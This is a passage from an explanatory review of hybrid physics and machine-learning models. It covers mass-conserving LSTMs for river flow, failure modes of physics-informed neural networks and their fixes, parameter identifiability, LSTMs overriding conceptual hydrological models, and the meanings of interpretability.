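The numbers in i add up to one and divide the day's rain among the cells. The matrix R moves water between cells, and each of its columns adds up to one, so the total stays the same. The fractions in o determine how much water, h, leaves each cell. The network calculates i, R and o from inputs such as temperature, sunlight and the basin's fixed attributes. Adding the last two equations gives c(today) + h = m, and the total of m is yesterday's total plus the rain, so the model conserves water whatever the network's weights are.

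Some rain evaporates or sinks into deep aquifers instead of reaching the river. The model puts this water in cells that act as an unobserved sink, and leaves those cells out when it adds up the river's flow. Hoedt and colleagues trained a network to add up marked numbers in a list, and it learned a similar solution by itself. It collected the marked numbers in one cell and put most of the others in a "trash cell".

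On 447 US basins, an ensemble of ten MC-LSTMs had a median NSE of 0.744, slightly below an LSTM ensemble's 0.763. The best conventional model that conserves mass, a version of HBV, scored 0.676. The MC-LSTM underestimated the highest 2% of flows by a median of 14.7%, slightly less than the LSTM's 15.7%.

In an ablation on five basins, Hoedt and colleagues also stopped the input gate i, the redistribution matrix R or the output gate o from conserving water. Each change made predictions worse, and changing R worsened them most. Conservation is therefore important to this design, but the ablation doesn't show that the design is better than an ordinary LSTM.

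Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, used the MC-LSTM to test Beven's suggestion. They took 530 US basins and two rainfall data sets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals disagree, so at least one must be biased. Daymet tends to show more rain in the east. They compared an LSTM, an MC-LSTM and the Sacramento model, a conceptual model that also conserves water. The training data covered 1999–2008 and the test data 1989–1999. The median NSEs were:

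| Rainfall data | LSTM | MC-LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The Sacramento model carried the rainfall bias into its flow predictions. With Daymet, it predicted far too much flow across the eastern United States, which led Frame and colleagues to conclude that Daymet probably overestimates rain there. Yet both networks scored higher with Daymet than with NLDAS. Despite their bias, the Daymet data contained more useful information about river flow, which the networks, unlike the Sacramento model, could extract.

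The MC-LSTM probably coped because it could send surplus rain to its sink. The Sacramento model can also remove water through evaporation, but only as its formulas allow. However, a sink can only remove water, so if gauges miss so much mountain snow that the river carries more water than the recorded precipitation, the MC-LSTM cannot match the flow over the long run.

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing mass conservation generally harms predictions but accounts for "only a small fraction" of the gap between deep learning and conceptual models. With Daymet data, the LSTM's median NSE is 0.12 higher than the Sacramento model's and 0.01 higher than that of the mass-conserving MC-LSTM. With NLDAS data, the MC-LSTM's median NSE is no lower than the LSTM's. Measured by Kling–Gupta efficiency, the LSTM did better in 323 basins and the MC-LSTM in 208 with Daymet, but with NLDAS the MC-LSTM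 did better in 282 and the LSTM in 249.

The evidence for harm is clearer in mutual information, which measures how much a model's predictions reveal about the observed flow. With Daymet weather data, the LSTM scored 0.40, the MC-LSTM 0.37 and the Sacramento model 0.33. The difference between the two networks is about two fifths of the gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model. Frame and colleagues treat this difference as an upper limit on the harm from enforcing conservation, because the networks also differ in other ways, such as how the MC-LSTM handles unmeasured water.

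They attribute most of the gap to the Sacramento model's structure (its particular stores and flow formulas). That would make it a case of overly simple equations, but the comparison can't fully separate the effect of structure from that of training. They calibrated the Sacramento model on each basin separately and trained the networks on all the basins together, so some of the networks' lead may come from seeing more data. Hydrologists still disagree about the constraint itself. *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network* starts from this disagreement and compares the two networks again on many basins.

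### True equations that are hard to train on

A PINN can fail even when its equation is exactly right and there are no faulty measurements. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues showed this in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021), using simple equations whose solutions they could calculate independently. The networks received only the equation, the starting state and the boundary conditions.

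One test was the convection equation, which describes a pattern drifting at a constant speed β:

∂u/∂t + β·∂u/∂x = 0

If the pattern starts as sin(x), the solution is sin(x − βt). The second test was a reaction equation, ∂u/∂t = ρu(1 − u), in which u grows and then levels off at 1. The third added diffusion, ν·∂²u/∂x², which spreads u out. Krishnapriyan and colleagues also tried two remedies, and the errors below are relative to the size of the true solution:

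| Equation | Ordinary PINN | With remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 20 | 75% | 1.0% | curriculum |
| Convection, β = 30 | 90% | 2.0% | curriculum |
| Convection, β = 40 | 96% | 5.3% | curriculum |
| Reaction, ρ = 5 | 98% | 7.1% | time marching |
| Reaction, ρ = 10 | almost 100% | 6.9% | time marching |
| Reaction–diffusion, ρ = 5, ν = 2 | 51% | 1.2% | time marching |
| Reaction–diffusion, ρ = 5, ν = 6 | 96% | 1.7% | time marching |

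In the curriculum, they trained the network on a slow drift first and used the resulting weights as the starting point for a faster one. In time marching, they trained it on a short interval and used its final prediction as the starting state for the next interval. Neither remedy changed the network's architecture, so the ordinary PINNs' failure was not caused by too small a network.

One difficulty is that a wrong solution can have a low loss. The function u = 0 satisfies the convection equation exactly and violates only the initial condition. A network's prediction can therefore match the initial sine wave, drop quickly to zero and stay there, violating the equation only during the drop. Failed networks do predict zero over most of the time interval.

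The loss is also badly conditioned: it is far more sensitive to some changes in the solution than to others. If the network's solution contains an error a·sin(kx), where a larger k means finer ripples, taking the derivative multiplies the size of the error by k. The convection term therefore contributes (βka)² to the penalty, apart from a constant factor, so an error with k = 10 adds 100 times as much as an equally large error with k = 1. Diffusion involves a second derivative, so its ratio is 10,000.

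On a grid of N points, the finest ripples have k proportional to N, so Krishnapriyan and colleagues estimate that the imbalance grows as (βN)² for convection and (νN²)² for diffusion. A simple optimiser must take steps small enough for the most sensitive directions, so it barely moves in the others. They add that conditioning is only one of several causes.

Reducing the penalty weight made the loss easier to minimise, but the solutions no longer obeyed the equation and the error stayed high.

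### How far have researchers repaired PINNs?

By 2025 researchers could solve the standard test problems with an ordinary PINN. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, did it by storing numbers with 64 bits instead of the usual 32:

| Equation | Error with 32 bits | Error with 64 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 50 | 69% | 0.6% |
| Reaction, ρ = 5 | 98% | 2.7% |
| Wave | 27% | 0.8% |
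| Allen–Cahn (separating mixtures) | 97% | 1.6% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to rounding in L-BFGS, the usual optimiser for PINNs, which estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps. The standard software stops L-BFGS when the weights change by less than 10⁻⁷. But 32-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish 1 from 1.00000001, so small but useful steps are rounded to zero and training stops early. When Xu and colleagues used 64 bits to continue training a network that had failed on the convection problem, the loss fell only slightly but the error fell steeply. The network had not been trapped in a separate local minimum of the loss, as many researchers had believed.

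Higher precision isn't always enough. Xu and colleagues checked the equation at 10,201 points. In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) repeated the wave problem with 64-bit precision but only 144 points. The network failed because it overfitted, satisfying the equation at those points but violating it between them.

Adding a penalty on the slope of the violation fixed this by keeping the violation small around each point. Together with 64-bit arithmetic, the added penalty cut the error on all four standard problems to less than a tenth of the best earlier results, with far fewer points. The two explanations are compatible, because rounding can stop training too early on a dense grid and a sparse grid can allow a false solution.

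Better optimisers also help. According to *Coupling-Robust Accuracy in Multiphysics Physics Informed Neural Networks via Kronecker-Preconditioned Optimization* (2026), the SOAP optimiser, which rescales steps to counteract bad conditioning, achieved the best accuracy yet on ten benchmarks. Those tests used fixed coefficients, so they don't show what happens as equations become more strongly linked. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) provides theory for optimisers that use curvature, but only for linear equations and extremely large networks. *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (2026) argues that such optimisers and 64-bit arithmetic are not enough, and proposes more expressive networks.

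These repairs work on textbook equations, but harder equations still cause trouble. *LIGO-PINN* (Anurag, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is unclear how to design a curriculum when an equation has several parameters, and that moving the checking points to difficult regions still fails on complex equations. *PINNeval* (von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer, November 2026) reports that difficult training still consistently limits PINNs, especially when a problem has many dimensions or combines very different scales. It also finds that researchers often test a new remedy with otherwise outdated training settings, which makes the remedy's benefit hard to judge.

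### A soft constraint that helped

A much simpler penalty improved an LSTM for one US river basin. Gebre, Talreja and Hashemi-Beni (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Short-Term Flood Prediction*, penalised the network if it rained and the predicted flow was lower three days later. For example, if the prediction fell from 5 to 3 millimetres per day, the penalty was 2, and they added 0.1 times this to the loss. A second, weaker penalty discouraged sudden jumps in the flow.

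Adding the penalties raised the LSTM's Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) from 0.244 to 0.256 when it was trained on all the data, and from 0.204 to 0.232 when it was trained on only 5% of the data (78 examples). When Gebre and colleagues doubled the rainfall in a test, the predicted flow rose steadily with the penalties and fluctuated erratically without them.

This is weak evidence because the gains are small, the experiment covers one basin and the baseline was poor. The LSTMs that Frame and colleagues trained on hundreds of basins had a median NSE above 0.7. Gebre and colleagues also removed both penalties at once, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rule about rain and how much from smoothing.

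Still, a soft constraint can be the better choice when a rule is only roughly true, like the rule about rain. A river falling after a flood will keep falling through a light shower, and a hard constraint would prevent the model from predicting this correctly. A penalty with a weight of 0.1 lets the model break the rule when the data clearly contradict it.

### Choosing how firmly to impose a law

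Built-in knowledge is most likely to help when it holds for the measurements as well as the real system, and when the network can still be trained reliably with it. The penalty that helped Hur and colleagues' network met both conditions fairly well, because they had already screened their growth data and each run was a single smooth curve with measurements along it. Krishnapriyan and colleagues' networks were given an exactly correct equation, but had no measurements after the starting state to keep them from learning a false solution.

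If the form of an equation is doubtful, a modeller can impose it as a soft constraint or let a network correct it, so that the model can depart from it given enough data. But softening is the wrong approach when the equation is correct but hard to train on, as the experiments with smaller penalty weights showed. In that case, the modeller needs higher precision, more checking points, a better optimiser or a design that needs no penalty. The MC-LSTM, for example, conserves mass through its structure, so its loss needs no term for the water balance.

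If a conservation law is certain but the measurements are incomplete, adding an unobserved sink to the model is usually better than enforcing the law loosely. *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative Dynamical Systems* (2020), which applied an early MC-LSTM to rivers, argues that models sometimes have to enforce conservation loosely because all data contain errors and some flows go unmeasured. A sink provides this flexibility while still accounting for the water, because the model records how much the sink removes.

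An unlimited sink weakens the water balance constraint. The balance still ensures that the river can't carry more water than the recorded rain plus what was already stored, but it no longer determines how much of the rain must reach the river. The sink also mixes real evaporation with errors in the rainfall data, so a modeller can't treat its contents as an estimate of evaporation. If a basin has an unmeasured spring, or gauges that record too little rain, the model needs an unobserved source instead.

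Some uses require strict conservation even if it makes predictions slightly worse. Frame and colleagues give the example of whole-Earth models, which have to track water as it moves between land, rivers, sea and air over long periods. If every basin lost a little water that the model didn't pass on to the air or the ground, the simulated planet could eventually dry out.

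## Does the learned part leave the mechanism intact?

The learned part often alters the mechanism. A conservation law built into the model's structure holds whatever the network learns, but the network can fit effects that the equations should describe, so that a fitted constant no longer measures what its name suggests. A network that sets a mechanistic model's parameters day by day can also switch off whole parts of that model. In experiments on 671 British river basins, a deliberately absurd water model with a neural network controlling its parameters predicted river flow better than a plausible model with constant parameters.

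### Many splits, one prediction

Suppose a quantity x declines according to

dx/dt = −0.5x − 0.1x²

A modeller knows the form of the first term but not its constant, and lets a network g learn the rest:

dx/dt = −kx + g(x)

The model matches the truth if k = 0.5 and g(x) = −0.1x². But it matches equally well for any other k, provided that

g(x) = (k − 0.5)·x − 0.1x²

If k is 2, for example, the known term removes x too quickly, and the network adds 1.5x to compensate. If k is 0, the network accounts for all the removal of x. Every version makes the same predictions, so measurements of x cannot distinguish them, however many or precise they are. The parameter k is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the available data cannot determine a unique value for it.

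Takeishi (2026) points out in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* that a flexible learned part can make a parameter unidentifiable even if the data would have determined it in the mechanistic model alone. If the network is trained as well as possible for each value of k, the remaining loss is the same for every k (zero in this example), so training stops at whatever k it happens to reach.

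This does no harm if the modeller only wants to predict x under familiar conditions, but it matters if the modeller needs the value of k itself, for example when k is the rate at which a patient's body clears a drug.

An obvious way to choose between the versions is to prefer the one with the smallest learned term. Write a for k − 0.5 and suppose the data cover values of x from 0 to 1. The average of g² is then

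∫₀¹ (a·x − 0.1x²)² dx = a²/3 − 0.05a + 0.002

The average g² is smallest when a = 0.075, which gives k = 0.575. This solution is unique, but the true k is 0.5. The true split has an average g² of 0.002, 16 times the minimum. The rule picks the wrong k because −0.1x² and −kx both fall as x rises, so a larger k can account for part of the unknown term.

The answer also depends on the range of the data. With data from 0 to 2, the same rule gives k = 0.65. With data from −1 to 1, it gives exactly 0.5, because no straight line through the origin can reproduce any of the x² term over that range. In general, the rule finds the true constant only if the known term cannot reproduce any of the missing term over the range of the data.

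### Remedies and what they assume

Yuan Yin and colleagues built the smallest-term rule into their APHYNITY method in 2021. The method assumes the mechanism should explain as much of the data as it can. It also relies on the hybrid being a sum, because otherwise a small g would not mean that the mechanism produces most of the output.

Takeishi and Alexandros Kalousis proposed a more general penalty in the same year. They compare the full hybrid's prediction with that of a reduced version, in which something simpler replaces the network, and penalise the difference. In the serial bioreactor model, a modeller could replace the learned growth rate with the Monod formula. The penalty also works for hybrids that are not sums, but the modeller has to design a sensible reduced version for each one. It relies on the true system staying close to the mechanism-only prediction. In the example above,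 the reduced version is −kx and the difference in the rate of change is g itself, so the penalty again gives 0.575.

Double machine learning, which Cohrs and coauthors have suggested for models of carbon flows, takes a different approach. Suppose plant growth y depends on light t and temperature z:

y = θ·t + g(z) + noise

At a given temperature, average growth is θ times the average light plus g(z). Subtracting this from the equation cancels g:

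y − average y at z = θ·(t − average t at z) + noise

So the modeller trains one network to predict growth from temperature and another to predict light from temperature. θ is then the slope of the growth left unpredicted against the light left unpredicted. The method assumes that light still varies at a given temperature, that its effect on growth is proportional and adds to the other effects, and that no unmeasured factor influences both light and growth. It cannot recover k in the example above, where the known term and the network both depend on x, because predicting x from itself leaves no remainder.

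The most dependable remedy is extra information, such as separate measurements of the mechanistic part's output. Even a few of these help to determine its parameters. Takeishi cites two methods that use such calibration data, but for many systems no such data are available.

### Looking for a simple network

Takeishi's method assumes that the right parameters leave the network with a simple task. With the wrong parameters, the network may still fit the data, but only with very specific weights. The method therefore looks for solutions that still fit the data after small changes to the weights.

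For example, suppose one value of θ gives a loss of (w − 1)², where w is a network weight, and another gives 100(w − 1)². Both losses are zero at w = 1. If w shifts by 0.1, however, the first loss rises to 0.01 and the second to 1. Ordinary training has no reason to choose between the two values of θ, while a method that minimises the worst loss within 0.1 of w chooses the first. Each training step works like this:

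1. shift the network's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest
2. calculate the gradient there
3. return to the original weights and use that gradient to update them and θ

This is a version of sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing method for helping networks generalise. The usual version shifts every parameter, but Takeishi shifts only the network's weights, because a loss that hardly changes with θ is a sign that the data cannot determine θ. For a simulated pendulum, the method cut the error in the estimated parameter from 0.037 to 0.0037, but it made little difference in most of the other tests.

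Takeishi compared four ways of training hybrids. The errors in the estimated parameters, averaged over five runs, were:

| Test | No safeguard | Penalty on weights | Penalty on learned term or on departure from mechanism | Sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, from positions | 0.0199 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0040 |
| Reacting, diffusing chemicals | 0.00093 | 0.00007 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
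| Pendulum, from images | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Real wind tunnel | 0.696 | 0.695 | 0.044 | 0.022 |

In the top two tests the hybrid is a sum, which suits the smallest-term rule. But in the pendulum test, that rule's predictions were about five times worse than those of the other methods. The network needed to learn the missing friction term, and a penalty strong enough to protect the known term probably also suppressed the friction. Sharpness-aware training was less exact but kept the predictions accurate. It did best in the bottom two tests, where the network transforms the mechanistic model's output.

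A fifth test used a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force is not proportional to its extension v. The known part was the force αv, and the missing parts were friction and a force proportional to v³. This hybrid is also a sum, yet the smallest-term rule had an error of 0.187, compared with 0.013 for sharpness-aware training. The difference may be due to overlap between the known and missing forces. The v³ force has the same sign as v and grows with it, so changing α can account for part of that force. A pendulum has less overlap because its friction depends on its speed, which has little correlation with its position over a full swing.

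These results don't show that flatness always leads to the true parameters. Takeishi states that, without specific assumptions about how the data arose, no such method is certain to find the correct value, and that there may be no single correct value. In the wind tunnel test, for example, the "true" value was only a reference value that the data set's creators suggested.

### A nonsensical river model that predicts well

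A modeller who lets the network choose the parameters of a complete mechanistic model, without adding a learned term, might expect the mechanism to be safe. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested this by giving an LSTM control of three conceptual hydrological models, two of which were deliberately bad:

- **SHM**, the Simple Hydrological Model, is a plausible model close to HBV. It has stores for snow, soil water, fast flow, intermediate flow (interflow) and slow groundwater flow (baseflow), and eight parameters.
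- **Bucket** has a single store and two parameters. One sets how fast the store drains and the other scales evaporation.
- **Nonsense** sends rain and melted snow straight into the groundwater store. The water then moves up through the interflow store to the soil, and from there into the river.

The LSTM's inputs were the weather and each basin's fixed attributes, such as its soil and climate. It produced new parameters for each day, which the water-store model used to calculate the flow. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained each hybrid on all the basins together, using data from 1980 to 1997, and tested it on data from 1998 to 2008.

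Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, repeated the experiment on all 671 basins of the British CAMELS data set. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues report these median NSEs:

| Water-store model | Constant parameters | Parameters set daily by an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.747 | 0.839 |
| Bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 |

An LSTM that predicted the flow directly scored 0.865. The 2024 experiment, which scored 669 basins, gave almost the same results.

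All three hybrids did worse than the plain LSTM, and the best of them contained the least hydrology. The Nonsense hybrid outperformed SHM with constant parameters, including in 60% of the basins in the 2024 experiment, even though Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had calibrated SHM separately for each basin. They also repeated the test on 60 basins with little human influence on the flow, conditions that should suit conceptual models. The Bucket hybrid again matched the LSTM, at 0.88, and the Nonsense hybrid scored 0.82 against SHM's 0.76. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) found that hybrids also performed much like LSTMs on extreme floods.

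In the Bucket model, a store releases water at a rate Q = S/k, where S is the amount of water it holds and an LSTM sets k to anything from 1 to 500 days. If the store holds 100 millimetres, the LSTM can produce any flow from 0.2 to 100 millimetres per day by varying k. The equation still holds every day, but it barely constrains the flow.

The water balance is harder for the LSTM to override. The plain LSTM had an NSE below zero in three basins, while the SHM hybrid had one in 44. Of those 44, 37 were also among the worst basins for SHM with constant parameters, so Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect errors in the weather data. A plain LSTM can learn to correct for such errors, but a hybrid has to account for the water recorded in the data. The hybrids therefore still conserved mass, but the LSTM could override the way water moves between stores, because that depends on the parameters it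 controls.

### Soil moisture from the wrong model

Supporters of hybrids often check the mechanism by comparing its internal variables with data not used in training. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the water in each model's soil store (or its only store) with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a data set that combines a land-surface model with weather observations. The median correlation for the SHM hybrid was 0.86, which looks like good evidence that its soil store represents soil.

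But the correlation was 0.85 for the Nonsense hybrid and 0.82 for the Bucket hybrid. Soil moisture depends strongly on recent rain and evaporation, and all the models receive both as inputs. Almost any store that fills when it rains and empties in dry weather will rise and fall at about the right times. Correlation also doesn't depend on a variable's scale, so a store can hold ten times too much water and still have a correlation of 1.

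The plain LSTM did even better on this test. In earlier work, Lees and colleagues trained a small additional model, called a probe, to estimate soil moisture from an LSTM's internal memory. Its estimates had a median correlation of 0.9 with ERA5-Land. Unlike the hybrid, the probe needs some soil moisture data for training, although a simple one needs little.

Comparing the SHM hybrid with SHM itself gives better evidence. Soil moisture in the two models had a median correlation of 0.96, so the LSTM had not changed its timing much. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues conclude that letting an LSTM set the parameters "partially" compromises the model's physical meaning.

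Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also looked at how the parameters changed over time. In one basin, two of the soil parameters followed the seasons, and a groundwater parameter slowed drainage in dry periods, which is physically reasonable because dry soil conducts water less well. In another basin, most parameters fluctuated rapidly. Letting the parameters vary daily raised the NSE there from 0.73 to 0.90, four times the gain in the seasonal basin. The researchers attribute the rapid changes to flaws in SHM's structure, which the LSTM could compensate for only by changing the parameters.

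### Measuring how much the network does

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues wanted a number that would show how much an LSTM compensates for a flawed mechanism. If the mechanism is exactly right, constant parameters are enough and the LSTM has nothing to do. If it is wrong, the LSTM has to keep changing the parameters. They measure this activity by its entropy, which is low when a set of values is tightly clustered and high when it is spread out:

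H = −∫ p(x)·log p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability density of the values. If a parameter varies evenly over a range of width w, its entropy in nats is H = log w. This is 0 for a width of 1, −2.3 for a width of 0.1 and −4.6 for a width of 0.01, and it falls towards minus infinity as the parameter approaches a constant.

Parameter entropies are hard to compare between models with different numbers of parameters. Three independent parameters with widths of 0.1 have a joint entropy of −6.9. Adding a fourth with a width of 0.01 lowers this to −11.5, although the other three vary as much as before. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measure the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the internal numbers between −1 and 1 from which a final layer calculates the parameters. If every LSTM has the same number of hidden states, the entropies are comparable, and a plain LSTM can serve as the benchmark.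 On this view, the mechanism helps if the hybrid has lower entropy than the plain LSTM, and makes the task harder if the hybrid has higher entropy.

The entropy estimate is based on the distance between each day's hidden states, treated as a point, and a nearby point. With 64 hidden states, halving all the distances lowers the estimate by 64·log 2, or about 44 nats.

They first tested the measure on simulated rivers, using real rain and evaporation data from five British basins. The true model was a single store that released

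Q = S^1.2/24

and lost 0.8 times the potential evaporation. The LSTM with ten hidden states controlled several versions of this model, and all of them fitted the flow almost perfectly:

| Mechanism given to the LSTM | What the LSTM did | Entropy compared with plain LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| True structure | kept the parameters nearly constant, at the true values | lower |
| True structure plus an unnecessary threshold | set the threshold to zero and found the true values | lower |
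| One store with Q = S/k and an overflow | varied k | higher |
| Two stores with Q = S/k | varied both drainage constants | higher |

The true structure had the lowest entropy, and the two-store model the highest. k had to vary because reproducing the true flow with Q = S/k requires k to equal 24/S^0.2, which is about 15 when the store holds 10 millimetres and 9.6 when it holds 100. The accuracy scores did not reveal the differences in entropy or the variation in k.

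### Bypassed stores

The results for the 671 real basins were much less favourable to the mechanisms. The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of them. The median entropies, with 64 hidden states in every network, were:

| Model | Median entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | −151.2 |
| Nonsense hybrid | −128.2 |
| SHM hybrid | −113.1 |
| Bucket hybrid | −111.0 |

If the difference is spread evenly over the 64 hidden states, the SHM hybrid's states were about 1.8 times as widely scattered as the plain LSTM's. A hydrologist would consider SHM the most plausible of the three structures, but it had the lowest entropy in only eight basins.

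Álvarez Chaves and colleagues then looked inside the hybrids for one basin, where the Nonsense hybrid had the lowest entropy. The LSTM controlled the groundwater store's drainage so that the amount of water in it hardly changed, which removed most of the store's effect. Any water above the soil store's capacity flows straight out, and the LSTM kept adjusting that capacity to match the contents, so new water passed through at once. The capacity averaged 83.5 millimetres in the hybrid, compared with 398.6 millimetres with constant parameters. These changes left, in effect, a single store with a delay.

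The LSTM also rearranged SHM in this basin, leaving the groundwater store unused and sending most of the water through the fast-flow store. SHM with constant parameters already predicted the flow well there, and the hybrid's predictions were only slightly different, so comparing the two flow curves would not have revealed the change. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, conclude that calling such a hybrid interpretable because of its prescribed structure is "risky at best", and whether it can still be useful for understanding a river depends on the kind of interpretation one wants.

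Feeding a water model's output into an LSTM as an extra input does not solve the problem. When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues tried this with all three models, none of the combinations beat the plain LSTM. The output of the Nonsense model lowered the LSTM's entropy in almost 80% of the basins, so an input can evidently make prediction easier without being physically meaningful. The other two models had little effect overall.

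### Objections to the entropy measure

In the published discussion of *When physics gets in the way*, the referees Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang doubted that low entropy shows a mechanism is faithful. Many combinations of parameters and stores can produce the same series of river flows, a problem hydrologists call equifinality, and the LSTM may simply have found a combination that is easy to control. The Nonsense hybrid supports this objection, since its easily changed structure gave it the lowest entropy of the three hybrids. The final paper accepts that low entropy does not prove that the LSTM left the mechanism intact, and recommends inspecting the parameters and stores as well.

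High entropy is ambiguous too. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let the LSTM vary only one of SHM's eight parameters, which should preserve more of the mechanism than varying all eight. Entropy was much higher, however, because the LSTM had to make all its corrections through that one parameter. Entropy therefore tracks how active the network is rather than how much of the mechanism it has overwritten.

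Blougouras and Jiang also asked whether the results would hold for LSTMs of other sizes, and how to compare entropies when the models are not equally accurate. All the models were almost perfect in the simulated test but, as Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge, not on the real rivers. A less accurate hybrid might have low entropy because its LSTM does less to improve the predictions. This could help explain the position of the Nonsense hybrid, which was the least accurate of the three, but it cannot explain that of the plain LSTM, which had the lowest entropy and the highest accuracy. A second, anonymous referee wrote in *Review for HESS manuscript* that logical problems might leave the findings inconclusive.

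Blougouras and Jiang also object that the experiment tests whether a water model helps an LSTM to predict flow, whereas hydrologists usually add the LSTM to help the water model. Hydrologists may accept slightly worse predictions in return for estimates of evaporation or soil moisture. That is a reasonable aim, but it requires the model's stores to represent real stores of water, and the soil moisture test could not distinguish a plausible structure from an absurd one.

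The Bucket and Nonsense hybrids predicted well despite their structures, and the LSTM visibly bypassed stores in the one basin whose stores Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined in detail. These findings are the strongest evidence that the LSTM can override the mechanism, and they do not depend on entropy. Because only one basin was examined this way, it is uncertain how often the LSTM bypasses stores. The results also come from one country and one way of building a hybrid, in which every parameter could change every day.

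### Could overwriting reveal a simpler model?

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues are hopeful about the bypassed stores because if an LSTM consistently switches off part of a model, that part may be unnecessary, and what remains may be a simpler and better description of the river. In their simulated test, the LSTM recovered the true model by setting the unnecessary threshold to zero, and the remaining parameters stayed almost constant.

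The simulated data contained no noise, though, and the true model was among the LSTM's options. In the real basin, the parameters of the simplified Nonsense model kept changing, so the LSTM was still supplying much of the prediction. To show that the LSTM had found a better structure, a modeller would have to build a single store with a delay, keep its parameters constant and test it on new data. The Bucket model is close to this, and with constant parameters its median NSE over all the basins was only 0.582. The hybrid had the same structure, so its rise to 0.852 came from changing the parameters daily.

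## What kind of interpretability does a hybrid offer?

A hybrid usually has measurable internal quantities and parameters with physical names. With extra work, it may also yield a short formula for its learned part. No design guarantees an explanation of why the system behaves as it does, because that depends on whether the equations describe what happens in the tank or the river. Advocates call all of these "interpretability". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that researchers use the word for several different things, often without saying which one they mean.

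### Four meanings of the word

For hybrid models, it helps to separate four meanings, which the bioreactor can illustrate:

- **Meaningful parameters:** a constant in the model stands for a property of the system, such as the yield Y, which an engineer could measure in a separate experiment.
- **Checkable internal quantities:** the model calculates things that instruments can measure, besides the one it is meant to predict. A bioreactor model fitted only to cell counts still predicts how much sugar is left.
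- **A readable formula:** a person can see from the formula how one quantity depends on another. The Monod formula has two constants. A network with three inputs and three hidden nodes has about 16 weights, and nobody could tell by looking at them whether faster stirring speeds up growth.
- **An explanation:** the model gives the real reason for what happened, for example that the cells stopped growing because the sugar ran out.

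A model can have some kinds of interpretability without others. The Monod formula is readable but doesn't explain why growth levels off. A weather model built on the laws of motion can be used to explain a storm, but nobody could work through its calculations by hand. The Nonsense river model has named parameters and measurable stores, but its account of how water moves is absurd.

The six hybrid designs differ in what they can supply:

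| Design | Meaningful parameters | Checkable internal quantities | Readable formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on simulations | none | only extra outputs the modeller asks for | no |
| Penalty (PINN) | constants in the equation | variables in the equation | for the equation, not the network |
| Parallel correction | those of the mechanistic model | its stores, which may not match the corrected prediction | for the uncorrected part |
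| Built-in law | few | the conserved quantity | rarely |
| Serial rate | those outside the learned rate | the stores and the learned rate | for the balances, and for the rate if it has few inputs |
| Learned parameters | all, but their values may vary | all stores and flows | for the equations, not for the rule that sets the parameters |

These entries are upper limits, because a parameter that the data cannot determine keeps its physical name but says little about the system.

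The readable part of a hybrid also tends to be the part that people already understood. An engineer writes out the mass balances because they are already known, and uses a network for the growth rate because nobody could derive it. To learn something new from the hybrid, the engineer has to interpret the network. A plot is enough if the network has one or two inputs, but a formula would help if it has more.

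### Turning a learned term into a formula

Symbolic regression, which searches for such a formula automatically, works roughly like this:

1. calculate the trained network's output for many inputs
2. build candidate formulas from the inputs, constants and operations such as +, ×, ÷ and exp
3. adjust the constants in each candidate to fit the network's output
4. score each candidate by its error plus a charge for every symbol it contains
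5. alter and combine the best candidates, and repeat

Suppose the true growth rate in a bioreactor is S/(1 + S), a Monod formula with both constants equal to 1. If the network has learned this rate exactly, the search can find a·S/(K + S) with a = K = 1. This formula has zero error, and longer formulas incur a larger complexity penalty without fitting any better.

Now suppose noisy measurements have left small errors in the learned rate:

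| Sugar (S) | True rate, S/(1 + S) | Learned rate | 0.8·(1 − e^(−S)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.177 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.320 | 0.315 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.506 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.785 |

Every learned rate is within 0.024 of the true rate, but the Tessier equation, shown in the last column, fits the learned rates almost four times as closely as the best Monod curve. The two formulas are about equally long, so the penalty on symbols doesn't rule out the Tessier equation. The search would therefore return the wrong law, which predicts a growth rate of 0.80 instead of 0.98 at a sugar level of 40.

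New measurements would fix this, but sampling the network at a thousand sugar levels instead of five would not, because the samples would all contain the network's errors. The two formulas already differ by 0.11 at a sugar level of 10, so writing them down at least shows the engineer where to measure next.

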